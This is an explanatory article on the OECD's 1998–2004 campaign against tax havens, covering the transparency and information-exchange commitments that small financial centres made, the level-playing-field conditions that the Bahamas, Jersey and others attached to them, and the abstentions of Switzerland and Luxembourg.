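# The level-playing-field condition in tax havens' transparency commitments

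## What the small financial centres were asked to promise

In the early 2000s more than thirty small financial centres, most of them islands, promised the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that they would open their financial records to foreign tax authorities. The OECD is the body through which the richer market economies coordinate economic policy. A small financial centre is a small jurisdiction that sells financial services to people and companies resident elsewhere, and the OECD labelled most of those involved "tax havens". Many of the centres attached a level-playing-field condition, under which they would carry out their side only if OECD members and rival centres accepted equivalent duties on the same timetable. They feared that their customers would otherwise move to a competitor that had promised nothing. Small states that host data centres could make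 the same demand of an agreement to restrict artificial intelligence if larger powers stayed outside it.

### How an account abroad hides income

Most rich countries tax their residents on interest earned anywhere in the world. Suppose a dentist lives in a country that taxes interest at 40 per cent, and keeps a million euros with a bank on an island that does not tax it. The deposit earns 40,000 euros a year, so she owes 16,000 euros at home. If she leaves the interest off her return, her tax office is unlikely to notice. It could demand the figures from a domestic bank but not from the island bank, because a tax administration's powers stop at its own border, as the OECD's *Model Manual on Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes* (2021) explains.

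An island's zero tax rate does not lower a foreign investor's tax bill at home. She gains only because her home tax authority never learns of the account, and only the island's government can make the bank disclose it. In the 1990s such a government often could not have helped even if it had wanted to. *Harmful Tax Competition* (1998), the OECD report that opened the campaign, described jurisdictions whose laws allowed anonymous accounts or otherwise kept investors' details from the local tax authorities, which then had nothing to pass on. Some of them had signed treaties covering tax fraud, or tax crimes linked to offences such as drug trafficking, but still refused access to bank records for the routine work of detecting avoidance.

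An individual can use a tax haven to hide income from the tax authority at home. A company can use one to book profits on paper where the tax rate is low, which it may do openly. The OECD's 1998 project addressed both problems, but by 2001 the OECD had largely narrowed its demands to measures against hidden income.

### Two sets of tests

OECD ministers had asked for the report in 1996, and the organisation's Council approved it in April 1998, with Luxembourg and Switzerland abstaining. It contains four tests for a tax haven:

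- The jurisdiction levies no tax, or only a nominal tax, on the relevant income.
- Its laws or administrative practices prevent effective exchange of information with other governments.
- Its legal and administrative rules operate without transparency.
- It does not require that the activity booked there be substantial.

A place had to meet the first test. A zero rate was not normally enough by itself, though it could be if the place offered itself to non-residents as a way to escape tax at home. The importance of the other three tests depended on the case.

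OECD members also offered inducements to mobile finance, which the drafters treated separately as preferential tax regimes. Such a regime is a favourable rule, for example for insurance subsidiaries or group headquarters, in a country that otherwise collects a normal income tax. Three of the four tests for these regimes are nearly the same as those for havens. The fourth is "ring-fencing", which means that the country excludes its own residents or its own market from the regime, so that the revenue loss falls on other countries.

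The OECD justified the split by what each side stood to lose. It argued that a country that funds its public services without an income tax has no interest in stopping a race to the bottom and so will probably not cooperate, while a country that relies on income tax has revenue at risk and will more readily agree to joint action. That prediction is plausible, but the split also led to unequal treatment. The OECD judged a haven as a whole jurisdiction and put its name on a list, while it judged a member one regime at a time and gave it five years to remove the harmful features. Because the OECD reserved the haven label for places without a real income tax, the label did not cover a country with ordinary taxes and strict bank secrecy, even if its banks were useful to tax evaders. The OECD left the tax treatment of interest on cross-border bank deposits to a separate study.

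### The lists of June 2000

OECD reviewers began with 47 candidate jurisdictions, which they had picked from published sources. Six did not meet the tests for a tax haven. Another six (Bermuda, the Cayman Islands, Cyprus, Malta, Mauritius and San Marino) promised before publication to change, so the OECD left them off its list of havens. The OECD's *Towards Global Tax Co-operation* (2000) named the remaining 35, which included Andorra, Monaco, the Bahamas, Panama, Nauru and Vanuatu. The list marks thirteen as tied to OECD members: eight were British overseas territories or Crown dependencies, two belonged to the Kingdom of the Netherlands, two (the Cook Islands and Niue) governed themselves in free association with New Zealand, and one was the US Virgin Islands.

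The same report has a second list, of 47 potentially harmful preferential regimes in 21 of the 29 countries that were then members (the match with the 47 candidates is a coincidence). It includes Belgium's co-ordination centres, Ireland's International Financial Services Centre and the foreign sales corporations of the United States. The regimes were listed as only potentially harmful because the reviewers had not yet made an overall assessment of any of them or studied their economic effects.

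Members then reviewed their own regimes and afterwards each other's. In its progress report of early 2004, the OECD (2004) counted 18 regimes as abolished or being abolished, 14 as amended and 13 as harmless on further analysis. A Swiss practice and a Luxembourg holding-company regime were still unresolved. Members did make concessions, but they also made the final decision on which of their own regimes were harmful.

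The 35 jurisdictions faced a tighter procedure. The OECD planned a further list, of "uncooperative tax havens", for 31 July 2001, and would automatically include any of the 35 that had not by then publicly committed to ending its harmful practices. They had until 31 December 2005 to end those practices. OECD members had to remove the harmful features of their own regimes by April 2003, but taxpayers already using those regimes could keep their benefits until 31 December 2005.

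### What a commitment contained after 2001

Before the further list appeared, the OECD changed what it was asking for. Several jurisdictions had complained that they did not know in enough detail which features they had to eliminate. Some member governments and some havens had misgivings about the substantial-activities test. In its November 2001 progress report, the OECD (2001) stopped asking for commitments on that test and made 28 February 2002 the new deadline for commitments.

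The stated reason was that real activity is hard to measure. The 1998 report had already conceded that it is difficult to distinguish financial and management services, which may involve real activity in some circumstances, from a "paper company", which plainly has none. Reviewers had therefore used rules that discouraged substantial domestic business as a proxy. After talks with the jurisdictions, the committee in charge concluded that it should not use this method to decide who was uncooperative.

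A centre could now keep its zero rate and keep registering companies that did nothing locally, as long as it held records and answered questions about them. Jurisdictions that had committed earlier could reconsider that part of their promise. Members got no matching relief because the ring-fencing test still applied to their regimes. Belgium and Portugal, which abstained from the 2001 report, still objected to this imbalance in 2004.

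What remained was a promise in two halves. The first, transparency, concerned what the authorities of the small centre could find out:

- **Ownership.** They must have access to information on the beneficial owners, the people who really stand behind a company, trust or other entity of any type.
- **Accounts.** Entities must draw up accounts to generally accepted standards and have them audited or file them. Very small transactions and purely local businesses could be exempt.
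- **Bank records.** The authorities must have access to bank information that may be relevant to criminal and civil tax matters.
- **Tax rulings.** There must be no secret rulings, and no rates that a taxpayer can negotiate.

The second half was the duty to pass such information on when another country's tax authority asked for it in a specific inquiry. In a criminal case, the centre had to answer even if the conduct was not a crime under its own law. In a civil case, it had to answer even if it did not need the information for its own purposes. The civil requirement matters most for a centre without an income tax, because its officials would otherwise hardly ever have a reason to collect the data.

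Commitments to exchange information and to keep records are each of little use without the other. *The OECD Initiative on Tax Havens* (Jackson 2010), a paper for the US Congress, reports a criticism of the information article in the OECD's model tax treaty: a state can avoid the duty to hand over information by never setting up the means to collect it. The record-keeping duties closed part of that gap, at least formally.

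Each committed jurisdiction (a non-OECD jurisdiction whose promise the OECD had accepted) then had twelve months to agree an implementation plan. The end date stayed at 31 December 2005. When the British Virgin Islands committed, the OECD (2002) announced that by that date the territory would make its tax system and financial regulation more open and be able to answer OECD countries' requests for tax information. In return, the OECD kept the territory off the coming list and invited it to the Global Forum, the OECD-hosted body in which members and committed jurisdictions work out the standards.

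### One request, and what it misses

The duty covered only exchange on request, in which a state hands over tax information about a named case after another state asks for it. Eleven committed jurisdictions and a group of OECD members wrote a model treaty for the purpose, the OECD's *Agreement on Exchange of Information on Tax Matters*. Under that model, the dentist's tax office might write as follows (the letter is invented):

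> We are examining the income tax of Clara Holm, dentist, for 2006. In December 2005 she transferred 1,000,000 euros from her bank here to Harbour Bank in your jurisdiction. She has declared no foreign interest. To assess her tax we need copies of the 2006 statements of any account she holds at Harbour Bank. Our law would let us obtain such statements from a bank in our own country, and this request conforms with that law and with our agreement. We have asked Ms Holm and her bank here, and neither could or would supply them.

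The letter contains everything the model requires: the person, the information sought and its form, the tax purpose, the grounds for believing that the information is on the island, the likely holder, and statements that the request is lawful and that the office has tried the means available at home. The island's authority has 60 days to point out any defect. If it cannot supply the statements within 90 days, it must explain why. It may not refuse on grounds of bank secrecy. Once the tax office has the statements, it can assess the missing 16,000 euros.

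But the office could write that letter only because a domestic bank had recorded the transfer. If a relative abroad had paid the money straight into the island account, the office would have had no name to put in the letter. It also could not ask for the accounts of all its residents, since the model rules out "fishing expeditions". The drafters did ask for a liberal reading, and an account number can stand in for an unknown name. In one of their examples, a taxpayer withdraws his savings in cash, visits one bank in each of two countries and comes home without the money. His tax authority may ask both countries for information, but it must already have traced him to the banks.

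Automatic exchange removes that requirement. Every year, without a request, the island would send data on all non-residents' accounts to their home tax authorities, including Holm's account and those of people nobody suspected. The 2002 model does not cover automatic exchange but leaves states free to add it.

Later figures give an idea of the difference in scale between exchange on request and automatic exchange. According to the OECD, members of the Global Forum received over 300,000 requests between 2009 and 2020, whereas in 2019 alone nearly 100 jurisdictions automatically exchanged data on 84 million accounts. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because a request usually concerns someone already under inquiry, and many of the 84 million accounts must belong to people who had declared them. Still, a tax office that relies on requests will miss most of what it has no prior reason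 to look for.

### Treaties and penalties

States can agree to exchange information on request through either of two kinds of treaty. A tax information exchange agreement, or TIEA, covers only information exchange. A double tax treaty mainly settles which of two countries may tax cross-border income, so that the taxpayer does not pay twice, and it usually has an article on information exchange as well. A double tax treaty therefore benefits investors, whereas a small centre that signs a TIEA gives up secrecy and gets no tax relief for its customers in return. The 2002 model let the two parties choose which kind to sign, but a large country has little obvious reason to offer relief from double taxation to a place that hardly taxes income.

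For those that refused to commit, the OECD prepared defensive measures, the tax penalties and restrictions that states apply to dealings with uncooperative jurisdictions. Most of them work through a country's own taxpayers. If a company in a country with a 30 per cent profits tax pays a fee of 100,000 euros to a firm in a listed haven, and its government disallows the deduction, the company owes 30,000 euros more. In 2000 the OECD set out eleven such options, of which the main ones were:

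- refusing deductions, exemptions and credits for transactions with the haven;
- withholding tax on payments to its residents;
- taxing residents on the profits of companies they control there, even if those companies pay nothing out;
- denying tax credits or exemptions for dividends that come from the haven;
- requiring taxpayers to report their dealings with it, under threat of substantial penalties, and auditing them more often;
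- declining to sign double tax treaties with it, or ending existing ones.

The OECD also invited governments to take the list into account when allocating non-essential aid. The threat softened over time. The 2004 version has no special levies on transactions, and it lets taxpayers keep a deduction if they can show that a payment was genuine and at a market price. No member had to apply any of the measures. In 2001 the OECD had agreed not to start coordinated measures against havens sooner than against members with harmful regimes. In *The OECD List of Unco-operative Tax Havens*, Gabriel Makhlouf (2002), who chaired the OECD's tax committee, gave April 2003 as the earliest possible date.

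### The count

Most of the centres still committed. Eleven jurisdictions had done so by November 2001: the six that had promised before the June 2000 report, and Aruba, Bahrain, the Isle of Man, the Netherlands Antilles and the Seychelles. On 18 April 2002 Makhlouf announced that the total was 31, so 20 had committed within about five months of the decision to drop the substantial-activities test. The narrower demand probably helped, but the deadline fell in the same months, and the dates alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

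The seven jurisdictions that refused were Andorra, Liechtenstein, Monaco, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Nauru and Vanuatu, according to Agence Europe's *Model agreement on information exchange* (2002). Three more of the 35, Barbados, the Maldives and Tonga, belonged to neither the group that committed nor the group that refused. Tonga had already changed the laws and practices that put it on the list. Vanuatu committed in May 2003 and Nauru in December, which brought the total number of commitments to 33 and left five jurisdictions on the list of uncooperative havens.

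## How equal treatment was written into the commitments

Small financial centres began to demand equal treatment within weeks of the June 2000 list. In July the Isle of Man and the Channel Islands refused to reform unless other countries with similar systems had to reform too, and they complained that the list left out Switzerland and Luxembourg, as Accountancy Age reported in *Isle of Man commits to OECD reforms*. Both countries were OECD members and had abstained from the 1998 report. Over the next twenty months the centres made equal treatment a condition of their commitments, and the OECD accepted it.

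### From Barbados to a working group

Each centre was weak on its own, but many of them could meet through the Commonwealth, the association of Britain and its former colonies. Twenty-five of the 35 listed jurisdictions were current or former British colonies, as Martin Sullivan (2007) notes in *Lessons From the Last War on Tax Havens*, an essay on the political scientist J.C. Sharman's history of the dispute. The centres' governments started to co-ordinate at a Caribbean summit in July 2000 and a meeting of Commonwealth finance ministers in September. They promised not to sign up to the commitments, criticised the OECD in public and lobbied those of its members that seemed most sympathetic.

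The OECD and the Commonwealth Secretariat then organised a conference in Barbados for 8 and 9 January 2001. The OECD (2000) announced it in the same release as the Isle of Man's eventual commitment. The prime minister of Barbados chaired the conference, and more than 160 people attended, from 13 OECD countries, 26 other Commonwealth jurisdictions and bodies such as the International Monetary Fund.

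The conference led to a Joint Working Group co-chaired by Australia and Barbados. The other OECD members were France, Ireland, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and the other non-OECD members were Antigua and Barbuda, the British Virgin Islands, the Cook Islands, Malaysia, Malta and Vanuatu. The group was asked to find a political process for making commitments that everyone could accept. It met in London in January and in Paris in March, but the OECD recorded no agreed outcome in its 2001 progress report. Switzerland, Luxembourg and the United States had no seats, so the group could discuss how small centres should make their commitments but could not settle what those three countries would do.

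In March 2001 a group of small and developing economies founded the International Tax and Investment Organisation (ITIO) to represent them. Sullivan describes it as a vehicle for opposing the OECD, while its stated purpose was to help its members respond to international tax and investment problems. In November, Lynette Eastmond, who directed the ITIO's secretariat, asked whether OECD members would state that everyone must adopt uniform standards, and whether they would confirm that they would follow those standards themselves. The Bahamas Financial Services Board published her remarks.

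### The American call for equal standards

The United States gave the small centres leverage they had lacked. Under President Clinton, the Treasury had led the campaign against tax havens, and in February 2000 the administration proposed a law that would make taxpayers report payments to havens and deny them tax credits on income earned there. Paul O'Neill, who became Treasury secretary in January 2001, put parts of the OECD project under review and then, on 10 May, withdrew American support for its broader aims. According to Sullivan, a new lobby group called the Center for Freedom and Prosperity had prompted many letters from anti-tax conservatives in Congress. The Congressional Black Caucus had also written to O'Neill about the danger to fragile economies nearby.

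O'Neill wanted the project to continue and to deliver information about suspected American tax evaders, and he thought that unequal treatment was getting in the way. He made the case to a Senate subcommittee on 18 July 2001, in testimony that the Treasury published as *Statement of Paul H. O'Neill Before the Senate Committee On Governmental Affairs*. Under the timetable of 2000, co-ordinated measures against havens could begin on 31 July 2001, but measures against members could not begin before April 2003. The later date protected even members that exchanged little information and had not promised to improve. O'Neill called this twenty-month gap unfair. He said that OECD members should accept standards and timelines "at least as rigorous" as those they set for outsiders, and that the small centres would be able to see whether members with significant financial centres made the necessary changes.

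He also had a practical reason. He told the senators that some centres were wary of signing an exchange agreement with the United States unless their competitors signed similar ones. If the OECD could assure each centre that its rivals would face the same duties, the United States might get agreements it had failed to get by negotiating alone.

Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the hearing, thought the threat of sanctions had been working without any such assurance. He pointed out that the Cayman Islands had accepted exchange provisions it had rejected for years (hearing record, Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, *What Is the U.S. Position on Offshore Tax Havens?*, 2001). Nine other jurisdictions had made similar promises, and almost all the rest of the listed havens had opened talks. In his view, the effort faltered only when O'Neill voiced his doubts.

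Six of Levin's ten jurisdictions had committed before the list appeared, so only four of the 35 on the list committed in the year after publication. That supports O'Neill's view that most centres found the terms unacceptable, but does not prove it. The centres also had reason to wait for the deadline, and from February 2001 they could hope that the United States would get the terms changed.

### The rule on equal timing

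The OECD wrote its concession into paragraph 32 of the November 2001 progress report, which said that co-ordinated defensive measures would not apply to uncooperative havens any earlier than to OECD members with harmful preferential regimes. The committee in charge acknowledged that the old timetable raised concerns about a "level playing field". According to O'Neill, the whole G7 had supported the change.

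The rule protected small centres from joint action but not from measures by a single large country. If an OECD member had still had a harmful regime in May 2003 and the others had been unwilling to penalise it, the OECD could not have started a co-ordinated campaign against Vanuatu. France could still have acted on its own by disallowing tax deductions for payments to Vanuatu, because the same paragraph left every member free to decide whether to apply measures, and whether to do so within the common framework.

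Paragraph 32 also compared the havens with only some OECD members, those with harmful preferential regimes, which are particular tax concessions. O'Neill had spoken of "similarly-situated" members and expressly included those with poor transparency or information exchange. An OECD country that taxed income normally but kept its banks' records secret was not obviously covered by paragraph 32, even though it might compete with the Bahamas for the same deposits.

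The paragraph dealt mainly with when penalties could start, not with who had to exchange information. A member could decline that duty altogether without breaking the rule. Four of the 30 members did not endorse the 2001 report. Belgium and Portugal abstained, and Switzerland and Luxembourg declared that their earlier abstentions still applied. The ITIO welcomed the OECD's new tone but said that more than a tenth of the OECD's members were now refusing what it asked of small countries. The centres had to negotiate terms for equal duties, as opposed to equal penalties, in their own letters.

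### The Bahamas commitment

By late February 2002 the OECD was accepting references to a level playing field in havens' commitment letters. Wendy Warren (2002), in *OECD Initiative*, welcomed this but asked to whom the phrase applied and when. Warren ran the Bahamas Financial Services Board, which the government and the finance industry had set up to promote the country as a financial centre. She wanted the condition to cover every OECD member, as well as Hong Kong and Singapore, which were neither members nor on the list of havens. She argued that the Bahamas should change nothing until competitors such as Delaware, Switzerland and Singapore had "agreed and implemented" similar changes. She also objected that a committed jurisdiction would have to finish its implementation plan before OECD members had to comply.

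The Bahamian government sent the OECD a draft by the 28 February deadline. On 5 March the Commonwealth's heads of government, including those of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, called for standards and timelines "no more onerous" for outsiders than for OECD members. The OECD accepted the Bahamian wording on 15 March, and the finance minister, Sir William Allen, submitted the letter two days later. The Bahamas Financial Services Board at first called it a "unilateral commitment", in *The Bahamas Reaches An Agreement With The OECD*, but by May was calling it a "negotiated agreement", in *OECD Agreement* (2002). Each description has some merit, since only the Bahamas made a promise but the OECD had approved the terms.

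The attorney general, Alfred Sears, went through those terms at a seminar in Nassau in May 2003, the Board reported in *Bahamas Monitoring Level Playing Field Conditions* (2003). The Bahamas had agreed to negotiate on six conditions.

One of the Bahamas' conditions was that the OECD would not put it on any list of uncooperative havens and that OECD members would not take co-ordinated measures against it. Every committed jurisdiction got the first of these assurances, but the Bahamas had made it a condition, so it also applied to later years. If the OECD had listed the Bahamas in 2005 for moving too slowly, the Bahamian government could have replied that the listing released it from its promise.

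The parity condition was part of a broader statement that the Bahamas would protect its economic interests and fiscal autonomy in all negotiations. According to Sears, the letter stipulated that a level playing field was critical to those interests and had to include all OECD members and those non-members "materially in competition" with the Bahamas in cross-border financial services. Allen (2002) had put the condition more strictly in *Statement On The Agreement Of A Commitment*, describing the letter as a framework within which treaty negotiations could take place, provided that all these countries had assumed equivalent obligations. Otherwise, he argued, business would move from one centre to another and the OECD would fail in its aim.

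Allen required competitors only to have "assumed" an obligation, whereas Warren wanted them to have implemented their changes. If Singapore had promised in 2005 to exchange information from 2006 but had passed no law to make that possible, it would have met Allen's condition but not Warren's. Sears's position in 2003 was close to Allen's, since he expected competitors to give the same commitments, in scope and time frame, by the time the Bahamas had to act. The OECD could thus satisfy the condition by collecting promises, although it needed one from every country concerned.

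Another condition was that OECD members would impose co-ordinated defensive measures on non-compliant members and non-members alike. This goes further than the equal-timing rule in paragraph 32, which the OECD could observe by penalising nobody. The Bahamian condition could be met only if OECD members penalised fellow members that refused to comply. The Board's summary of May 2002 gives April 2003 as the date for this, but the OECD had no way to ensure it, because it could not oblige any member to apply a measure. At the time, Sir Ronald Sanders, Antigua and Barbuda's high commissioner in London, wrote that it remained to be seen whether the OECD would keep its word when that meant sanctions against Switzerland and Luxembourg. The Board summarised his paper in *Caribbean Countries Have Earned The Right To Compete In Global Financial Services*.

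The Bahamas also required a full and equal seat in the Global Forum, but it joined too late to influence the Forum's most important standard, the model exchange agreement. In September 2000 the OECD had invited the jurisdictions that committed early to help draft the agreement, and it released the finished text in April 2002, a few weeks after it accepted the Bahamian letter. The Bahamas attended its first Global Forum meeting that October. It then joined a technical group on accounting records for trusts, partnerships and similar entities, where the rules were not yet settled.

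Two conditions could delay the commitment even if every competitor complied. The Bahamian parliament had to approve the detailed implementation of anything that existing law did not cover. The exchange of civil tax information on savings would wait for an international standard, which then depended partly on the European Union's unfinished talks about its savings directive.

In return, the Bahamas promised "negotiations" with individual OECD countries on the exchange of information in criminal tax matters by 1 January 2004 and in civil tax matters by 1 January 2006. It did not promise to reach an agreement with any particular country by either date.

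The Bahamas signed one exchange agreement in 2002, with the United States. Sears described it as broadly in line with the commitment. Exchange of information would start in January 2004 for criminal tax cases and in January 2006 for civil ones, and would cover only tax periods after those dates. He said other OECD countries could seek similar agreements if all the preconditions had been met. The Bahamas had agreed terms with its most powerful neighbour while Switzerland and Luxembourg were still uncommitted, but it still applied the condition to all other countries.

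### What other centres obtained

Jersey and Guernsey had committed on 27 February 2002, in identical letters. A note on Mondaq (2002), a legal and professional commentary website, says the commitments assumed that other jurisdictions, including OECD members, would face the common defensive measures if they failed to make equivalent commitments or to meet the 1998 standards. The two islands would also take part in the Global Forum on an equal basis. An assumption is weaker than Allen's "provided that". If it proved false, Jersey could complain that the basis of its letter had gone, but nothing in the note suggests that its duties would stop automatically.

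Jersey's letter also set a reciprocity condition, which differs from parity. The island would negotiate exchange agreements "subject to there being full reciprocity", according to the extract in the States of Jersey's *Tax Information Exchange Agreement with the United States of America* (2002), a government report to the island's parliament. Reciprocity means that the other party to the treaty has the same or equivalent provisions for exchange, including protection against unauthorised disclosure. If France asked Jersey for an agreement, the reciprocity condition would concern only French law, while parity would let Jersey refuse because of what Switzerland, a competitor, had failed to do.

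Jersey made little use of that possibility at first. By September 2002 its government was recommending an agreement with the United States, partly to show that its commitment to the OECD was genuine. But it insisted on terms at least as favourable as those in recent American agreements with comparable jurisdictions. In practice, it compared itself with the other small centres that were signing at the same time.

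The strongest claim about the Cook Islands' commitment comes from TrustNet, a company that managed offshore trusts there and had clients to reassure. *Cook Islands To Be Removed from OECD List Of "Tax Havens"* (2002) reports that the government had "effectively reserved the right to withdraw" if there was no level playing field and the islands' sovereignty, economic interests or fiscal autonomy might suffer. This right is better treated as TrustNet's reading of the commitment letter. The word "effectively" suggests that the company was interpreting the letter, not quoting an exit clause, and the OECD (2002) mentioned no condition when it announced the commitment on 27 March. TrustNet's article also wrongly dates the OECD's list of 35 to 1998. Its dates for information exchange are believable, though, because they match the timetable that other centres accepted, which covered tax years after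 2003 for criminal matters and after 2005 for civil ones.

Such a right to withdraw would also have worked differently from the Bahamian condition, which let the Bahamas wait, without anyone having to make a decision, until its competitors had acted. The Cook Islands would have had to start carrying out its promise, then withdraw openly and risk the OECD listing it as uncooperative.

The OECD (2002) announced that Jersey and Guernsey would establish effective exchange of information with its member countries by 31 December 2005, and it announced the commitments of the Cook Islands and the British Virgin Islands in nearly the same words. None of the three releases mentions a level playing field, although each refers readers to the full text of the commitment. Anyone who read only the announcements would have thought the commitments were unconditional. Sanders, however, wrote that most of the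 targeted jurisdictions had given conditional commitments by March 2002.

Vanuatu had the same objection but refused to sign. In early 2002 its finance minister, Joe Baumond Carlo, told Reuters that Luxembourg and Switzerland had to change first, in remarks that BBC News carried. Niue had taken a similar position but committed by April. Vanuatu held out and so spent about a year on the list of uncooperative havens.

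### The early commitments, and Barbados

Six jurisdictions committed before the June 2000 list was published and before the bargaining over parity began. The Cayman Islands, one of the six, agreed to exchange information on specific request, with the same two starting dates that other centres later accepted. It also promised to prevent the abuse of bearer shares, which belong to whoever physically holds them, and to advise its finance firms against aggressive marketing based on secrecy. The Maples Group's *Government Of The Cayman Islands* (2000), a collection of announcements and client letters from a local law firm, reports no condition about competitors. The OECD acknowledged at the time that the six letters, including Bermuda's, differed somewhat in form, but it described each as a full commitment.

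The early group gained by staying off the list of havens and helping to draft the model agreement. The later group got easier terms, since it escaped the substantial-activities test and could make its promise depend on competitors. A small centre that could bear a year and a half of bad publicity was better off waiting. The difference may have narrowed afterwards. The early group could also drop the substantial-activities test, and Sears claimed in 2003 that all committed jurisdictions took the same position on parity as the Bahamas. Makhlouf, speaking for the OECD's tax committee, said in April 2002 that they all had concerns about a level playing field.

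Barbados, which had hosted the conference and co-chaired the working group, came off the list without writing a letter. According to Sullivan, the OECD later decided that it did not belong there. Barbados therefore had no commitment to which it could attach a condition.

### Whom the conditions covered

Sharman called the usual condition the "Isle of Man clause". As Sullivan summarises it, a centre did not have to reform until every listed haven and every OECD member had committed to do the same. The name suggests that the Isle of Man obtained it first, but early descriptions of the island's letter of 13 December 2000 do not confirm this. The OECD's announcement mentions undertakings on transparency, non-discrimination and co-operation, but no condition.

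Sullivan also writes that the clause was extended in 2003 to cover outside competitors such as Hong Kong and Singapore. That date is too late for the Bahamas, since in March 2002 Allen was already describing a condition that covered non-members. Covering non-members may have become general in 2003, but at least one letter did so from the start.

| Commitment | Whose conduct counted | What they had to do |
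|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands, 2000 | Nobody else's, on the terms that Maples Group reported | Nothing |
| "Isle of Man clause", as Sullivan describes it | Every listed haven and every OECD member | Make the same commitment |
| Jersey and Guernsey, February 2002 | Other jurisdictions, including OECD members | Make equivalent commitments and meet the 1998 standards, or face defensive measures |
| Bahamas, March 2002 | All OECD members, and non-members in material competition with it | Assume equivalent obligations, or face defensive measures |
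| Cook Islands, March 2002, as TrustNet describes it | All OECD members and committed jurisdictions | Keep to a level playing field |

As Allen and Sears described it, the Bahamian condition covered classes of competitor and did not single out Switzerland or Luxembourg. Those two countries and the United States came under it as OECD members. Hong Kong and Singapore came under it only if they competed materially with the Bahamas. The familiar country names came from Warren, Sanders and the finance minister of Vanuatu, who argued for the condition or explained it.

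Describing competitors as a class had an advantage over naming them, because a new centre that started to win Bahamian customers in 2004 would have counted without any amendment to the letter. But neither Allen nor Sears said how much competition was material, so the government could argue for a longer or shorter list of competitors as it suited. The word "all" also made the condition very hard to meet. Even if 29 of the 30 OECD members and every competing non-member had promised equivalent exchange, the condition would have remained unmet if the last member refused.

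### Who would decide, and with what force

Neither Allen nor Sears mentioned an arbiter, a procedure for settling disagreements or a date for declaring the condition met. Sears said in 2003 that the Bahamas would continue to monitor developments within the OECD and keep its conditions in mind, which implies that the government meant to judge for itself. The Bahamas Financial Services Board's *Bahamas Reaffirms 2002 Commitment* (2009) records that the government itself declared that it was satisfied with progress in 2009.

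The OECD was already measuring the level playing field by how many centres had joined, while the Bahamas was asking whether any competitor had stayed out. On 18 April 2002 Makhlouf said that the OECD had "gone a long way towards achieving a level playing field", because a very large number of financial centres had committed to the same principles. Both could be right on that spring's figures, since the OECD had 31 commitments and four of its members were outside the 2001 report.

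The Bahamas could decline to negotiate on the ground that a competitor had promised nothing, and the OECD could respond by listing the Bahamas as uncooperative. Nobody had the authority to settle such a dispute, so the outcome would depend on how much damage the listing could do and how many OECD members were willing to back it with penalties.

The people who worked with the letters generally treated them as political documents. Powell, writing in Jersey's law review, says the OECD wanted, by February 2002, a "political commitment" to negotiate agreements. A paper from the ITPA, an association of tax planners, uses the same phrase for the Isle of Man's letter. Jersey's procedure also suggests that the commitment was political. A committee of its government made the commitment to the OECD and informed the island's parliament in a statement. For the agreement with the United States, the committee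 asked parliament for a vote and obtained a formal letter from the British government authorising Jersey to conclude it, because such an agreement creates international obligations.

A footnote to the 2001 report complicates this reading. In it, the United Kingdom confirmed that it remained responsible for international obligations arising from treaties, agreements "or commitments" that affected its territories. British officials evidently did not rule out that a commitment could be legally binding. Even so, a foreign tax office could not use a commitment letter to demand a bank statement. It needed a treaty in force and usually a new local law. The level-playing-field condition is therefore best understood as a political reservation to a political promise. Relying on it broke no treaty, but a centre could not go to court if its competitors failed to act.

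Sharman concluded that the havens "were in effect not committed to anything". The small number of treaties gives that judgement some support. Sullivan calculated that full exchange between the 30 OECD members and the 33 committed jurisdictions would have needed 990 bilateral agreements. In mid-2007 about 15 existed and another 40 were on the way.

But eight centres, including the Bahamas, Antigua and Barbuda, the British Virgin Islands and Jersey, had signed agreements with the US Treasury by the end of 2002, when the condition was plainly unmet. Those eight would make up about half of Sullivan's total. The promise to negotiate had some practical effect, at least when the United States was asking. The condition also cannot explain every missing treaty, because somebody had to ask for one and both sides needed officials to negotiate it. Jersey's government expected requests from several countries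 in 2002 but did not want to negotiate more than one agreement at a time because it lacked staff.

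## Why Switzerland and Luxembourg stayed out, and the conditions Europe set in turn

Switzerland and Luxembourg had rejected the OECD's demands since April 1998, and their refusal alone was enough to leave the Bahamian condition unmet. They could refuse without leaving the organisation or stopping its work. The same two countries also resisted when European Union governments tried to tax the interest that savers earned abroad, and the governments responded by setting conditions much like those of the Bahamas.

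### What an abstention does

The OECD's founding convention, published in the Dutch treaty series as *Verdrag nopens de Organisatie voor Economische Samenwerking en Ontwikkeling* (Tractatenblad, 1961), normally requires all members to agree to a decision or recommendation, so a single member can block one. A member can also abstain without blocking the proposal, which then applies to all the other members but not to the abstainer.

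Spain vetoed publication of the OECD's progress report, planned for July 2001, because of complaints about Gibraltar's financial arrangements, according to Accountancy Age's *OECD publishes delayed report* (2001). Spain insisted that Britain negotiate on Gibraltar's behalf. The report came out in November with a footnote in which Britain confirmed its responsibility for its territories' international obligations. Spain probably agreed to publication in return for the footnote.

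In a statement annexed to the OECD's 1998 report, the Swiss government wrote that it had seriously considered a veto in April of that year. It chose to abstain so that other members could go ahead. Switzerland and Luxembourg each declared that neither the report nor the accompanying recommendation would bind them. This made little legal difference, because the OECD convention gives binding force to decisions and the 1998 act was only a recommendation. It mattered more politically, because the governments that approved the report agreed to remove the harmful features of their tax regimes within five years, and Switzerland and Luxembourg made no such promise.

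The listed havens could not abstain as Switzerland and Luxembourg had. Antigua and Barbuda had no vote on the 1998 report, and if it had withheld its consent in 2002, the OECD would have named it as uncooperative. Switzerland withheld its consent and kept its seat on the committee that judged Antigua. Switzerland and Luxembourg still faced some scrutiny. The June 2000 list included three Luxembourg regimes and two Swiss ones, and both governments took part in the reviews that followed.

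### The reasons the two governments gave

Switzerland and Luxembourg called the 1998 report "partial and unbalanced". Ministers had asked in 1996 for measures against harmful tax competition in general, but the report covered only finance and other mobile services, leaving out manufacturing. It therefore threatened countries that depended on banking but not those that used tax breaks to attract factories.

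Switzerland and Luxembourg objected mainly to the report's position on bank secrecy. Luxembourg wrote that the report seemed to aim more at abolishing secrecy than at harmful competition. It accepted that courts should co-operate in criminal cases, including criminal tax cases, but wanted help between tax offices to stay within national law. Switzerland wrote that protecting personal data was legitimate and necessary, and that parts of the report conflicted with its legal system. It criticised five of the nineteen recommendations, three of which concerned information: reporting rules for foreign transactions, tax authorities' access to bank records, and wider exchange between governments.

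The two governments also offered a withholding tax as an alternative to exchanging information. The bank deducts the tax from the interest before the customer receives it, and nobody has to tell the customer's home country who she is. Under what Luxembourg called the "coexistence" model, each country would choose between withholding and exchange. Switzerland added that withholding cost less to administer and that the OECD had until then always treated it as an alternative.

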